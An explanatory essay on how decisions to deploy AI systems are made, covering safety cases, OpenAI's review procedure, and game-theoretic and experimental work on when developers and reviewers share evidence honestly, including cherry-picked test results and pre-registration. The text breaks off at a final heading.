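# Required arguments and shared stakes in decisions to deploy AI systems

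## Deployment decisions, required arguments and shared stakes

A deployment decision is a choice to release an AI system, restrict its use or hold it back. The system's developer usually proposes the deployment. A reviewer examines the proposal, and a decision-maker has the final say on whether to accept, change or reject it. These may be separate organisations or three offices of one company. They rarely have the same information or stand to lose the same amount if the system does harm.

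Two kinds of rule address those differences. An argument requirement makes anyone who proposes or opposes deployment state reasons and produce evidence, so that information comes into the open. Under a condition of shared stakes, participants gain and lose from the outcome in similar ways, so the same evidence would lead them to similar choices. They therefore have a motive to use the information towards the same end.

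### From proposal to decision

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. This covers publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run it, and offering access only through an interface that the developer controls. It also covers internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the system, and external deployment to everyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds gradual and gated release. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable can improve the safeguards and assess the system again, halt the deployment, or recall a model already on the market. Developers therefore often approve deployment with conditions or refuse it only provisionally.

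AI developers often give their most advanced systems to their own staff first, but outsiders know far less about how companies make that choice than about public releases. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that governance of internal use may be largely absent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal use as a separate stage, in which employees use a model for practical work after research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and before release to outside users. The model must pass a safety review before each advance. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

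Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the argument for safety, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and the decision-maker receives it. A regulator may both review the argument and make the decision. Inside a company, one team can write the argument, another can review it, and the leadership can decide.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out such a procedure in full. Staff test the model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. A capability threshold is a level of ability that OpenAI associates with a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm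 could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk once they are in place. The group can then recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest other conditions.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. The board of directors can reverse the decision. The leadership can also decide without the advisory group, so the people closest to the evidence have no veto.

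This is the written procedure as of April 2025, but it is changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's highest cybersecurity threshold for the first time and attached stronger safeguards to its release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine models during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

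### Where the two rules come from

Political philosophers have developed the fullest account of the duty to give reasons. Deliberative democrats, whose school of thought took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, hold that a vote makes a decision legitimate only if genuine discussion comes first. Jürgen Habermas, on whose work much of the school builds, distinguished trying to reach agreement through reasons from trying to get one's way through threats or rewards. Joshua Cohen turned the idea into a procedure in which participants must state reasons for their proposals, and the group accepts or rejects each proposal on those reasons, regardless of the proposer's standing. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued that other people must be able to understand the reasons and accept them as fair, and that the resulting decision binds everyone for a time but stays open to challenge.

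Much of this applies to AI. A reviewer who cannot follow a developer's test report has not received a reason in Gutmann and Thompson's sense. Their demand that decisions stay open to challenge has a close parallel in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Equality applies poorly, because Cohen's participants answer to no prior authority, while a company's advisory group answers to the executives who appoint it. Most of the people a dangerous model would hurt also have no part in the discussion.

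Engineers arrived at a similar duty after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had been checking whether designs followed specific rules, and critics objected that this gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. The safety case emerged as an alternative. It is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues stress that the developer must explain why the evidence is enough, so test results or a checklist of good practice do not qualify on their own. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them. Practitioners mostly think the method works, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way.

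AI companies have taken on parts of this duty. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), legislators increasingly build those documents into reporting requirements. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models approach a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how anyone would enforce this. Most such rules require the developer to justify going ahead, while few people have to justify holding back. OpenAI's advisory group is a partial exception, since it must give the leadership a rationale for whatever it recommends.

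The idea of shared stakes owes most to game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on the choices of others. Models of committees go back to Condorcet's work on juries in 1785. In the simplest models, every member wants the correct verdict and has imperfect information. Game theorists later gave the members different aims and studied whether they would still share what they knew. That depends largely on whether they want the same outcome, especially when they can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Landa and Meirowitz (2009), in *Game Theory, Information, and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that the philosophical and mathematical traditions need each other, and that game theory is well suited to working out how deliberative institutions work in practice. In deployment decisions, philosophers supply the duty to give reasons, and game theorists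 can study whether people with particular incentives will fulfil it.

### Arguing, bargaining and voting

Jon Elster, a social theorist who edited the collection *Deliberative Democracy* (1998), distinguished three ways a group that disagrees can reach a decision: arguing, bargaining and voting. Most deployment reviews probably mix them. People argue when they offer reasons meant to change what others believe, for instance about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. They bargain when they exchange promises and threats. For example, a safety team might drop its objection to a launch date in return for more staff, without anyone changing their estimate of the danger. Voting adds up people's existing positions. A vote can convey some of what the voter knows, but much less than the evidence behind it would.

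Meeting minutes may look the same whether the group learned something about the model or its departments made a deal. Either could be recorded as "The group agreed to deploy with additional monitoring." Written reasons make it easier to tell which happened.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and everyone agrees that it is dangerous with probability 0.2. Deploying a safe model gains 1. Deploying a dangerous one loses *L*. Holding back gives 0 in either case. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected value of deploying is

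(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *L*

and this is above zero exactly when

*p* < 1 / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold, the highest probability of danger at which a given party would still deploy. It works like a juror's standard of reasonable doubt. For the public, let *L* be 9, so that one dangerous release cancels the benefit of nine safe ones. The public's threshold is then 1/10. If the probability of danger is 0.2, deployment has an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the public would hold the model back.

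Suppose there is also a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both safe and dangerous models. Out of 100 such models, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. Of the safe models, 72 pass and 8 fail; of the dangerous ones, 2 pass and 18 fail. So 74 models pass, of which 2 are dangerous, and the probability of danger after a pass is 2/74, or 0.027. Of the 26 that fail, 18 are dangerous, so the probability of danger after a fail is 0.69. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4. A pass divides them by nine and a fail multiplies them by nine, because the test is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. A pass therefore puts the probability of danger well below the public's threshold of 0.10, and a fail puts it far above.

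In this calculation, a pass justifies deployment to the public only if the model was less than 50% likely to be dangerous beforehand. If that probability was 60%, a pass would lower it only to 14%, which is still too high. Even with a starting probability of 20%, a pass could not bring it under 10% if the test is right less than about 69% of the time. A developer who has to argue for deployment, rather than just report a pass, must state the starting estimate and the test's accuracy, so a reviewer can dispute them.

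The same calculation applies to restricted release. Suppose limiting access halves the gain from a safe model to 0.5 and cuts the loss from a dangerous one from 9 to 1. Without a test, restricted release is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the public, which is better than holding back. After a pass, full release is better (0.73 against 0.46), and after a fail the public would want neither.

If the only options are full release and holding back, good deliberation would lead to the decision that a fully informed public would make, meaning one that knows everything the participants know between them. Here that is the test result, so such a public deploys after a pass and holds back after a fail. On average this is worth 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 per model, against 0 for never deploying and −1 for always deploying. Someone who knew whether each model was safe would get 0.80. The 0.26 difference comes from the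 test's mistakes, which lead to 8 safe models being held back and 2 dangerous ones being released in every 100. A better test could recover that loss but discussion cannot, so a panel can deliberate well and still release a dangerous model.

A small committee illustrates the value of requiring arguments. Its three reviewers all share the public's stakes, but only one has seen the test result. If they vote without talking, the other two put the probability of danger at 0.2 and vote to hold back, so the committee's payoff is 0 whatever the test found. If the third reviewer must show the others the result before the vote, all three revise that probability to 0.027 or 0.69, depending on what the test found, and the committee's expected payoff rises to 0.54.

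The result settles the matter among these three because they share the same *L*. Other values lead to other choices:

| Loss *L* from a dangerous release | Deployment threshold | Without a test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Above 0.69 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| 0.44 to 4 | 0.20 to 0.69 | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| 4 to 36 (the public, at 9) | 0.027 to 0.20 | Hold back | Deploy | Hold back |
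| Above 36 | Below 0.027 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

A developer that would bear only a small part of the harm has a low *L*. If its *L* is below 0.44, it wants to deploy even a model that failed the test, and no argument based on the test will change its mind. Likewise, an opponent with an *L* above 36 will oppose deploying even a model that passed. Parties between those limits will follow the test result even if their stakes differ widely. For example, a party that puts the loss at 1 and a party that puts it at 30 disagree about deploying an untested model, but will agree once it has been tested.

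## When participants' word can be believed

In the committee of three, the reviewer who had seen the test result could show it to the others. Much of what people know about a model is harder to show. A developer's staff may have tried hundreds of informal prompts without keeping records, and a researcher may have formed a suspicion over weeks of use. The decision-maker then has only their word. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them. A speaker can withhold verifiable evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into those about cheap talk and those about verifiable evidence.

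Cheap talk can affect a decision only by changing what the listener believes. Whether it does depends on what the speaker stands to gain and lose.

### What a bare claim is worth

Suppose only the developer sees the result of the 90% accurate test, and tells the decision-maker "it passed" or "it failed". The decision-maker shares the public's stakes, so they will hold the model back unless the claim is convincing.

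A developer that would bear a loss of only 0.3 has a deployment threshold of 0.77, so it wants to deploy even a model that failed the test. It will say "passed" whatever the result, so a listener who knows its stakes learns nothing from the report. The decision-maker therefore holds back every model. This hurts the developer too, which gets 0 but would gain about 0.71 per model on average if it could make honest reports believable.

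If the developer's loss rises to 0.5, then in every 100 models it would gain 8 from the safe ones by passing off the failures as safe, but lose 9 from the 18 dangerous ones, so it prefers to tell the truth. Its word is then as informative as the test report. The developer's preference switches where 18 × *L* equals 8, at a loss of 0.44, which is about 5% of the public's loss. The developer can therefore be believed without having as much at stake as the public, as long as it has enough at stake to make the same choice as the public after each test result.

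The same problem can arise with a reviewer whose *L* is above 36. She would hold back even a model that passed, perhaps because she would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a success, so the decision-maker learns nothing when she says a model failed.

The decision-maker may not know whether a developer is honest. Suppose the developer either has a loss of 1 and reports honestly, or has a loss of 0.3 and always says "passed". A report of "passed" then lowers the probability of danger below the public's limit of 0.10 only if the decision-maker is at least 65% sure that the developer is the honest kind. If the decision-maker is less sure, even an honest developer can't get its model approved on its word alone.

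Shared stakes make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. Cheap-talk models always have an outcome in which the listener ignores the speaker because the words mean nothing, and the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully because the listener ignores them. This outcome exists even when an informative one does too.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

Participants have unusually little reason to lie about a pass-or-fail test, because small differences in their stakes rarely change which decision they prefer. Most safety evidence has more than two possible results. Suppose the developer's evidence could put the probability of danger anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A developer with a loss of 1 would deploy at any probability up to 0.5, while the public's limit is 0.10. When the probability falls between these two limits, the developer wants the decision-maker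 to believe it is lower than it is.

Such a developer can still recommend deployment whenever the probability of danger is below 0.5. But the average probability of danger across those recommendations is 0.25, so the decision-maker won't follow them. For the average to fall below 0.10, the developer's own threshold must be below 0.20, which means it must bear a loss of more than 4. This is 44% of the public's loss, compared with 5% under the pass-or-fail test. The exact figure depends on how the probabilities are spread, but finer evidence requires the developer's loss to be closer to the public's.

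Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much a speaker with a stake in a decision can convey when the decision is a matter of degree. Its best-known example fits the choice of how widely to release a model. Access runs from 0 (held back) to 1 (open to everyone). The evidence determines which level, *t*, is best for the public, and before anyone sees the evidence, every level is equally likely to be best. The developer knows *t* but wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is the gap between the level it prefers and the level the decision-maker prefers. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the level it wants and the level the decision-maker chooses.

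Exact honest reports can't last here, because if the decision-maker took them at face value, the developer would add *b* to each one. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can convey only which of several ranges *t* falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof, but confirmed the theorem and corrected the proof.

The number of ranges follows from one condition. On hearing a range, the decision-maker chooses its midpoint. If *t* lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the developer must be indifferent between naming either, so its preferred level, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. A little algebra shows that each range must then be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has length *d* and there are *N* ranges, their lengths add up to

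*Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

and since *d* has to be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a gap of 0.1, two ranges give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so the developer has two distinguishable messages. The ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the split is at 0.3. The decision-maker grants access of 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the higher one. If the right level is 0.2, the developer would like 0.3. The lower message yields 0.15 too little and the higher one 0.35 too much, so the developer tells the truth. With a gap of 0.25, two ranges give exactly 1, so the condition fails and the developer can convey nothing.

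| Preference gap *b* | Messages the listener can tell apart | Typical error in access (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |

The developer loses as much from this vagueness as the decision-maker does, and would gain from a smaller gap. With a gap of 0.1, "keep access narrow" means the right level lies within a band of 0.3, while "open it up" means it lies within a band of 0.7. The developer's statement is therefore more precise when it goes against the developer's own commercial interest.

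### Committees that talk before they vote

A review panel differs from a lone adviser because several people hold evidence and each also has a vote. For example, a panel of three might judge a model that is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each member runs her own test, which is right 70% of the time. The probability of danger is 0.07 after three good results, 0.30 after two, 0.70 after one and 0.93 after none. Two members have the public's stakes and a threshold of 0.10, so they want to deploy only after three good results. The third would bear a loss of 0.3 and has a threshold of 0.77, so she wants to deploy after even one. All three know each other's stakes.

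Deployment requires votes from all three members. Before voting, each member reports her test result in a straw poll, a nonbinding trial vote. Suppose the third member's test went badly. Her report can change the outcome only if both colleagues had good results, since otherwise they will vote to hold back whatever she says. If they did, two of the three tests went well and she wants to deploy, so she falsely reports a good result.

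Her colleagues can follow this reasoning, so they will disregard what she says. With only their own two good results to go on, they put the probability of danger at 0.16 and decide not to deploy. The model stays unreleased even though it passed all three tests and every member would have voted to deploy it if they had all known the results.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) established the general rule with a model of a jury that holds a straw poll before its verdict. If all the jurors would want the same verdict on any given evidence, they can share what they know truthfully under any voting rule. If they are known to want different verdicts on some evidence, no voting rule makes them all tell the truth. The condition for truthful sharing concerns only what people would choose, so the parties with losses of 1 and 30 in the earlier example meet it.

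Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, proved that unanimity supports full sharing of information only if everyone knows that all members always have identical preferences over the options. Majority rule can do better, provided members are unsure of one another's preferences. People often assume instead that requiring unanimity draws out the fullest discussion, since every member has to be won over.

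The reason again depends on when a statement affects the decision. Suppose two votes out of three are enough to deploy, and the bold member has a bad test result and is unsure how cautious her colleagues are. If both are cautious and had good results, falsely reporting a good result brings about the deployment she wants. If both are as bold as she is and had bad results, her false report persuades them to deploy a model that failed all three tests. Even she opposes that, but they outvote her. Under unanimity she wouldn't face this second danger, because she could lie in the discussion and still veto the deployment.

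Whether members are honest under majority rule depends on how likely each situation is. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example, every member loses the same amount from any decision she would have opposed if she had seen all the evidence. By their formula, when tests are 70% accurate, everyone is honest if each colleague has between a 43% and a 57% chance of being the cautious kind. With 90% accuracy, the range widens to between 26% and 74%, because a member with a good test expects others to have seen the same result.

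They conclude from this that making members declare their biases before a discussion is inconsistent with getting them to reveal everything they know. This is at odds with the ordinary practice of disclosing conflicts of interest. But the conclusion has limited application, since people on a company's review panel usually know who works for the product team. And if a single developer is advising a decision-maker, knowing the developer's stakes helps the decision-maker judge how far to believe it.

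Gerardi and Yariv (2006) showed in *Deliberative Voting* that if members can hold any form of discussion before the vote, including private messages and several rounds, every voting rule short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. Members can agree on a choice in discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. Members' willingness to reveal information depends on how the group will use it, and the group can use it the same way under a simple majority as under a three-quarters majority. Unanimity allows fewer outcomes because one person can break the agreement.

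Austen-Smith and Feddersen's *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (2002) had objected that this result assumes people will vote for an option they dislike because their vote makes no difference. Suppose four of seven members prefer one option, three prefer the other, and no evidence would change anyone's mind. If everyone votes as though their vote counts, a four-vote rule and a five-vote rule produce opposite decisions. Gerardi and Yariv answer that their result holds under this stricter assumption as long as nobody is a blind partisan, but all seven members in the example are. So the voting rule matters most on panels where some members have already made up their minds.

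The 2002 paper also calculates how strong members' private preferences can be before evidence no longer brings them to agree. Each member gives some weight to a private preference and the rest to choosing correctly. If individual tests are 90% accurate, one more result in one direction than in the other is enough for everyone to agree, as long as the private weight is below 44%. With 70% accuracy, the limit falls to 29%. More accurate evidence can therefore produce agreement despite a greater conflict of interest.

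Fully shared stakes also create a problem, because members who trust each other may leave the work of becoming informed to someone else. *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* (Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, 2024) studies voters who all want the correct outcome but must spend effort to become informed. Discussion lets some of them free-ride on what others learn, and it can produce a single well-informed expert whom everyone follows. It may make the group's decision more or less accurate.

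The running example has the same feature. For each reviewer who shares the public's stakes, one 90% accurate test is worth 0.54 per model, and a second, independent test adds 0.09. If running a test is a burden to a reviewer equivalent to losing 0.2, one of the three will run the first test and no one will run the second. But the second test would be worth 0.27 to the three of them together, which is more than the burden of running it.

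### How honest people are in experiments

These models describe incentives. Feddersen said in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that his own work on jury voting was "not a claim about how people actually reason". Several groups of researchers have put people in similar positions to find out how they reason.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, had groups of three or six guess which of two jars they were drawing from. Each person privately saw one ball, which pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, with or without a straw poll. Under unanimity without a poll, theory predicts that some people will vote against their own evidence, because their vote counts only if everyone else has voted the other way. The predicted share is 31% in groups of three, where over a third did so, and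 65% in groups of six, where nearly half did. Because all members had the same interest in guessing correctly, theory allows complete honesty in a straw poll. Most participants, but not all, revealed what they had seen.

Goeree and Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) used a similar task with groups of nine and let them chat freely. It compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups with common interests and groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the voting rules produced different decisions, much as theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank and groups decided better under every rule. People consistently told each other what they had seen. Gerardi and Yariv had also predicted that discussion would make voting rules matter less, but in their theory members with conflicting interests can still hide what they know.

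In Myers (2009), *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation*, groups of three met face to face to choose which of two candidates a political club should endorse. Each person earned five dollars if the group picked the candidate he or she had been assigned to favour, and ten dollars if it picked the eventual winner. Sometimes only one person knew a telling fact, such as a coming newspaper endorsement. Myers varied whether that person favoured the same candidate as the majority, and whether the others knew who held the extra information.

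| Who had the extra information | Groups reaching the decision best for the majority |
|---|---|
| A member in the minority, not identified to the others | 3 of 5 |
| A member in the majority, not identified | 4 of 5 |
| A member in the minority, identified | 4 of 5 |
| A member in the majority, identified | 7 of 7 |
| Everyone | 5 of 5 |

The pattern fits the theory, since groups did worst when the informed person had different interests and nobody knew to ask. However, with five to seven groups in each condition, the differences are not statistically significant, and Myers calls the results preliminary. Results on how often groups mentioned the private fact were mixed.

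Myers also tested a cause of silence unrelated to participants' interests. Psychologists have found since the 1980s that groups spend more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows. Telling the group who has special information largely removes this bias. The psychologists did not control what participants wanted, so some of the silence they recorded may have been strategic.

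People therefore seem somewhat less open than theory allows when their interests coincide, and more open than it predicts when they conflict. Myers notes the same excess honesty in earlier experiments with one informed speaker and one listener, though these mostly involved artificial tasks such as guessing random numbers. A mild dislike of lying could account for much of it. In the running example, a developer with a loss of 0.3 gains only 0.10 on average by passing off a failed model as safe, so a personal or reputational penalty slightly above that would make its reports honest. But a dislike of lying that keeps people honest when a few dollars are at stake may not be enough when the stake is a major product launch.

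### Reputation and the united front

Reviewers also want to look competent, which can distort what they tell outsiders even if they agree about the stakes. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models committee members who want both to choose well and to be thought able. Outsiders see the committee's decision but not its discussion. Able experts tend to reach the same correct view, so open disagreement suggests that someone on the committee is not able. Members therefore hide their disagreements from outsiders.

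Reviewers have an incentive to hide disagreement because it makes both of them look less able. Suppose each of two reviewers is equally likely to be able, in which case she always judges correctly, or weak, in which case she guesses at random. Outsiders start by giving each a 50% chance of being able. If the two agree in public, that chance rises to 60%, and if they disagree, it falls to 33%. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a unanimous recommendation came from clear evidence or from reviewers settling their differences in private.

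Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes the unexpected decision more attractive, because outsiders assume a committee would make it only if its members' evidence agreed. If companies release most models, for example, a panel might gain standing by blocking one. They found too that members distort what they tell each other when their preferences differ considerably from those of the person with the deciding vote.

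The order of speaking can add to the problem. A 2002 draft of Austen-Smith and Feddersen's *Deliberation and Voting Rules* cites work by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which advisers who speak in turn and care about their reputations may follow earlier speakers and withhold their own information. A junior reviewer who hears two senior colleagues call a model safe may repeat their verdict whatever her own tests found, and the decision-maker then wrongly counts it as a third opinion.

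## What changes when claims must come with evidence

A developer that would lose only 0.3 from a dangerous release can't get its model approved on its word alone. A reviewer who requires an argument can require the developer to include the test report itself. Because the developer can't fake the report, the reviewer can infer something from a missing one.

### Why silence counts as failure

Suppose the decision-maker shares the public's stakes and knows that the developer has run the 90% accurate test. If the model passed, the developer shows the report and the decision-maker approves the model. If it failed, the developer would rather not show the report. But the decision-maker knows that a developer whose model passed would have shown the report, so she treats a missing report as a failure and holds the model back. The developer and the public both do as well as they would if the developer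 always told the truth.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. Economists call the process unravelling because, when evidence varies in strength, the parties holding it disclose it in stages.

In the earlier example of how widely to release a model, a developer that wanted 0.25 more access than its evidence justified could convey nothing by talking. Suppose it can show its evidence instead. If the decision-maker gave silent developers the average level of access, 0.5, every developer whose evidence justified more than 0.5 would show it. Only developers whose evidence justified 0.5 or less would stay silent, so she would cut the access she gives for silence to 0.25. Developers whose evidence justified between 0.25 and 0.5 would then show theirs, and she would cut it again, to 0.125. This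 continues until silent developers get no access and everyone with better than the worst possible evidence has shown it, which leaves developers no way to get the extra 0.25 they still want.

The same holds when the choice is simply to deploy or hold back. When the evidence could put the probability of danger anywhere between 0 and 1, a decision-maker could act on a developer's word only if the developer stood to lose more than 4. If the developer can show the evidence, it doesn't need to have anything to lose. It produces the evidence whenever the probability is below the public's limit of 0.10, and the decision-maker holds back in all other cases, so an argument requirement can replace shared stakes.

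To interpret a party's silence, the decision-maker must know which decision that party prefers. A reviewer with an *L* above 36 wants to hold back even a model that passed. If she alone has seen the test and objects without producing it, the decision-maker should conclude that the model passed. An argument requirement therefore has to cover objections as well as proposals. The speaker's own stakes still matter for knowledge that nobody can put in a report.

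### When there may be no test to show

Silence about a test suggests a bad result only if everyone knows that the test took place. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when investors don't know whether a company manager has news, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

This can happen only if the reviewer would approve an untested model. The public would not approve one, so a developer gains nothing from hiding a failure from a reviewer with the public's stakes. A reviewer with an *L* of 3 would approve, because her threshold of 0.25 is above the starting probability of danger, 0.2. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer never ran the test. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are then untested, and 160 of those are dangerous. Of the 200 tested models, 148 pass and 52 fail, and 36 of the failures are dangerous. If developers show every pass and hide every failure, she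 sees no result for 852 models, of which 196 are dangerous. The probability of danger when she sees no result is therefore 0.23, which is still below her threshold, so she approves.

If the chance that no test exists is only 50%, the silent group consists of 500 untested models and 130 failures, and 190 of these 630 are dangerous. The probability is now 0.30, so she holds them all back and hiding a failure no longer works. In general, if *q* is the chance that no test exists, the probability of danger after silence is

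(0.2*q* + 0.18(1 − *q*)) / (*q* + 0.26(1 − *q*))

and this crosses 0.25 when *q* is about 70%.

The reviewer loses in both cases. When she approves silent developers, she approves the 52 failed models and loses 92 in total (a gain of 16 from the safe ones, minus 3 for each of the other 36). When she rejects them, she gives up 500 untested models worth 0.2 each to her, or 100 in total, and the developers of those models are rejected because others hid their failures.

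Her response also affects how many developers run the test. If she approves silent developers, one with a loss of 0.3 has no reason to test, because it gets approved either way. Untested models then stay common, so a developer's silence can plausibly mean that it hasn't tested. If she rejects silent developers, the developer must test to release its model, so it has a reason to do so even if nobody requires it.

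### Showing only the best result

A developer can also mislead with a genuine pass. Suppose it runs the 90% accurate test repeatedly, stops at the first pass and shows only that. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so a dangerous model has a fresh 10% chance of passing each time. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so it gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. A safe model does so with probability 1 − 0.1ⁿ, which is almost certain after two or three tries. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after the developer shows a pass is

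0.2(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / [0.2(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.8(1 − 0.1ⁿ)].

| Tries available | Chance that a dangerous model gets a pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Value to the public per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.027 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.046 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.064 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.093 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.105 | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.140 | 0 |

With five tries, a pass still justifies deployment but has lost almost all its value. With six, the probability of danger exceeds the public's limit, and a reviewer who knows about the retries holds back every model, including the safe ones. A reviewer who doesn't know about them puts the probability at 0.027 however many tries were made. With ten tries available, her approvals would give the public an average loss of 0.37 per model, so the public would do better if she had never seen a test.

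The same five tests are very useful if the developer reports them all, because the reviewer can then follow the majority of the results. This is worth 0.78 per model to the public. A model with one pass and four failures is dangerous with probability 0.995, yet a developer could have got it approved by showing only the pass.

A reviewer with time to look at only one result can still choose in advance which one counts. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker may show one of several equally informative signals. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order, so that showing the third, for example, implies that the first two were unfavorable. Under this rule, a pass on the first of the five tests puts the probability of danger at 0.027. A pass on the second implies that the first failed, which brings the probability back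 to 0.2. Only a pass on the first test can therefore lead to deployment, and the public's gain recovers from 0.06 to 0.54.

These calculations support requiring developers to enter each test in a register before running it, and then to report every result. The reviewer can then see which tests were registered and count any missing result as a failure, so a developer can't hide a failure by claiming it never ran the test. If a test gives the same answer every time, a developer could still run it in private first and register it only if the model passes. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing some of the tests herself and keeping them secret until the model is ready.

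Repeated tests are rarely fully independent. If a dangerous model fails because of some stable feature, it will probably fail again, so retries help the developer less than the table suggests. Small changes to the prompts or the scoring method give the developer more chances to get a pass.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unravelling requires reviewers to consider why a report is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the others to react, and their expectations were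 right on average.

A trusting reviewer can make a test worthless. Suppose the reviewer with an *L* of 3 now faces developers who all run the test. If she correctly treats silence as a failed test, she approves only the models that pass and gains 0.66 per model. If she takes silence to mean nothing, she leaves the probability of danger at 0.2 and approves the models that fail too. She then gains 0.20 per model, the same as if she approved every model without a test.

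The experiment was a simple game, and people whose job is to find fault with a developer's case may be more suspicious than its players. But they get little feedback that would teach them suspicion. If they hold back a model, they usually never find out whether it was safe, and if they approve one, they learn of a hidden failure only if something goes wrong. An organisation can make up for this by telling its reviewers to score any missing result as a failure, so that the response doesn't depend on each reviewer's instincts.

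### Panels whose members can show their results

Verifiable evidence also changes which voting rule suits a committee. In 2011 Jérôme Mathis modeled members who could prove what they knew, and his results reversed those Austen-Smith and Feddersen had found for members who could only talk. In his model, unanimity is the only voting rule that always supports full sharing of information, and under fairly general conditions uncertainty about preferences prevents it.

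The panel of three from the previous section shows why. Its two cautious members ignored their bold colleague's report because she would call a bad test good, so they held back a model that had passed all three tests. If members must back their claims with test results, she can still withhold a bad result, but her colleagues will treat her silence as a bad result and vote accordingly. If all three tests went well, all three members show their results and the panel deploys the model.

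When deployment requires a unanimous vote, a cautious member has no reason to hide a good result, since she can still veto. She loses that protection under majority rule. Suppose two votes are enough, and she has two bold colleagues who both had bad results. If she disclosed her good result, the probability of danger would fall from 0.93 to 0.70 and they would outvote her and deploy, so she would rather say nothing. If her colleagues don't know whether she is cautious or bold, they can't tell whether she is hiding a good result or a bad one.

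Mathis assumed that all members are equally well informed. If a member might have no result, her silence is ambiguous even under unanimity, for the reason Dye gave. A panel that wants to rely on unanimity should therefore make sure that each member has run a test and that the others know it. Unanimity also lets one very cautious member block a model that everyone else has good reason to approve.

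### Rules for a debate

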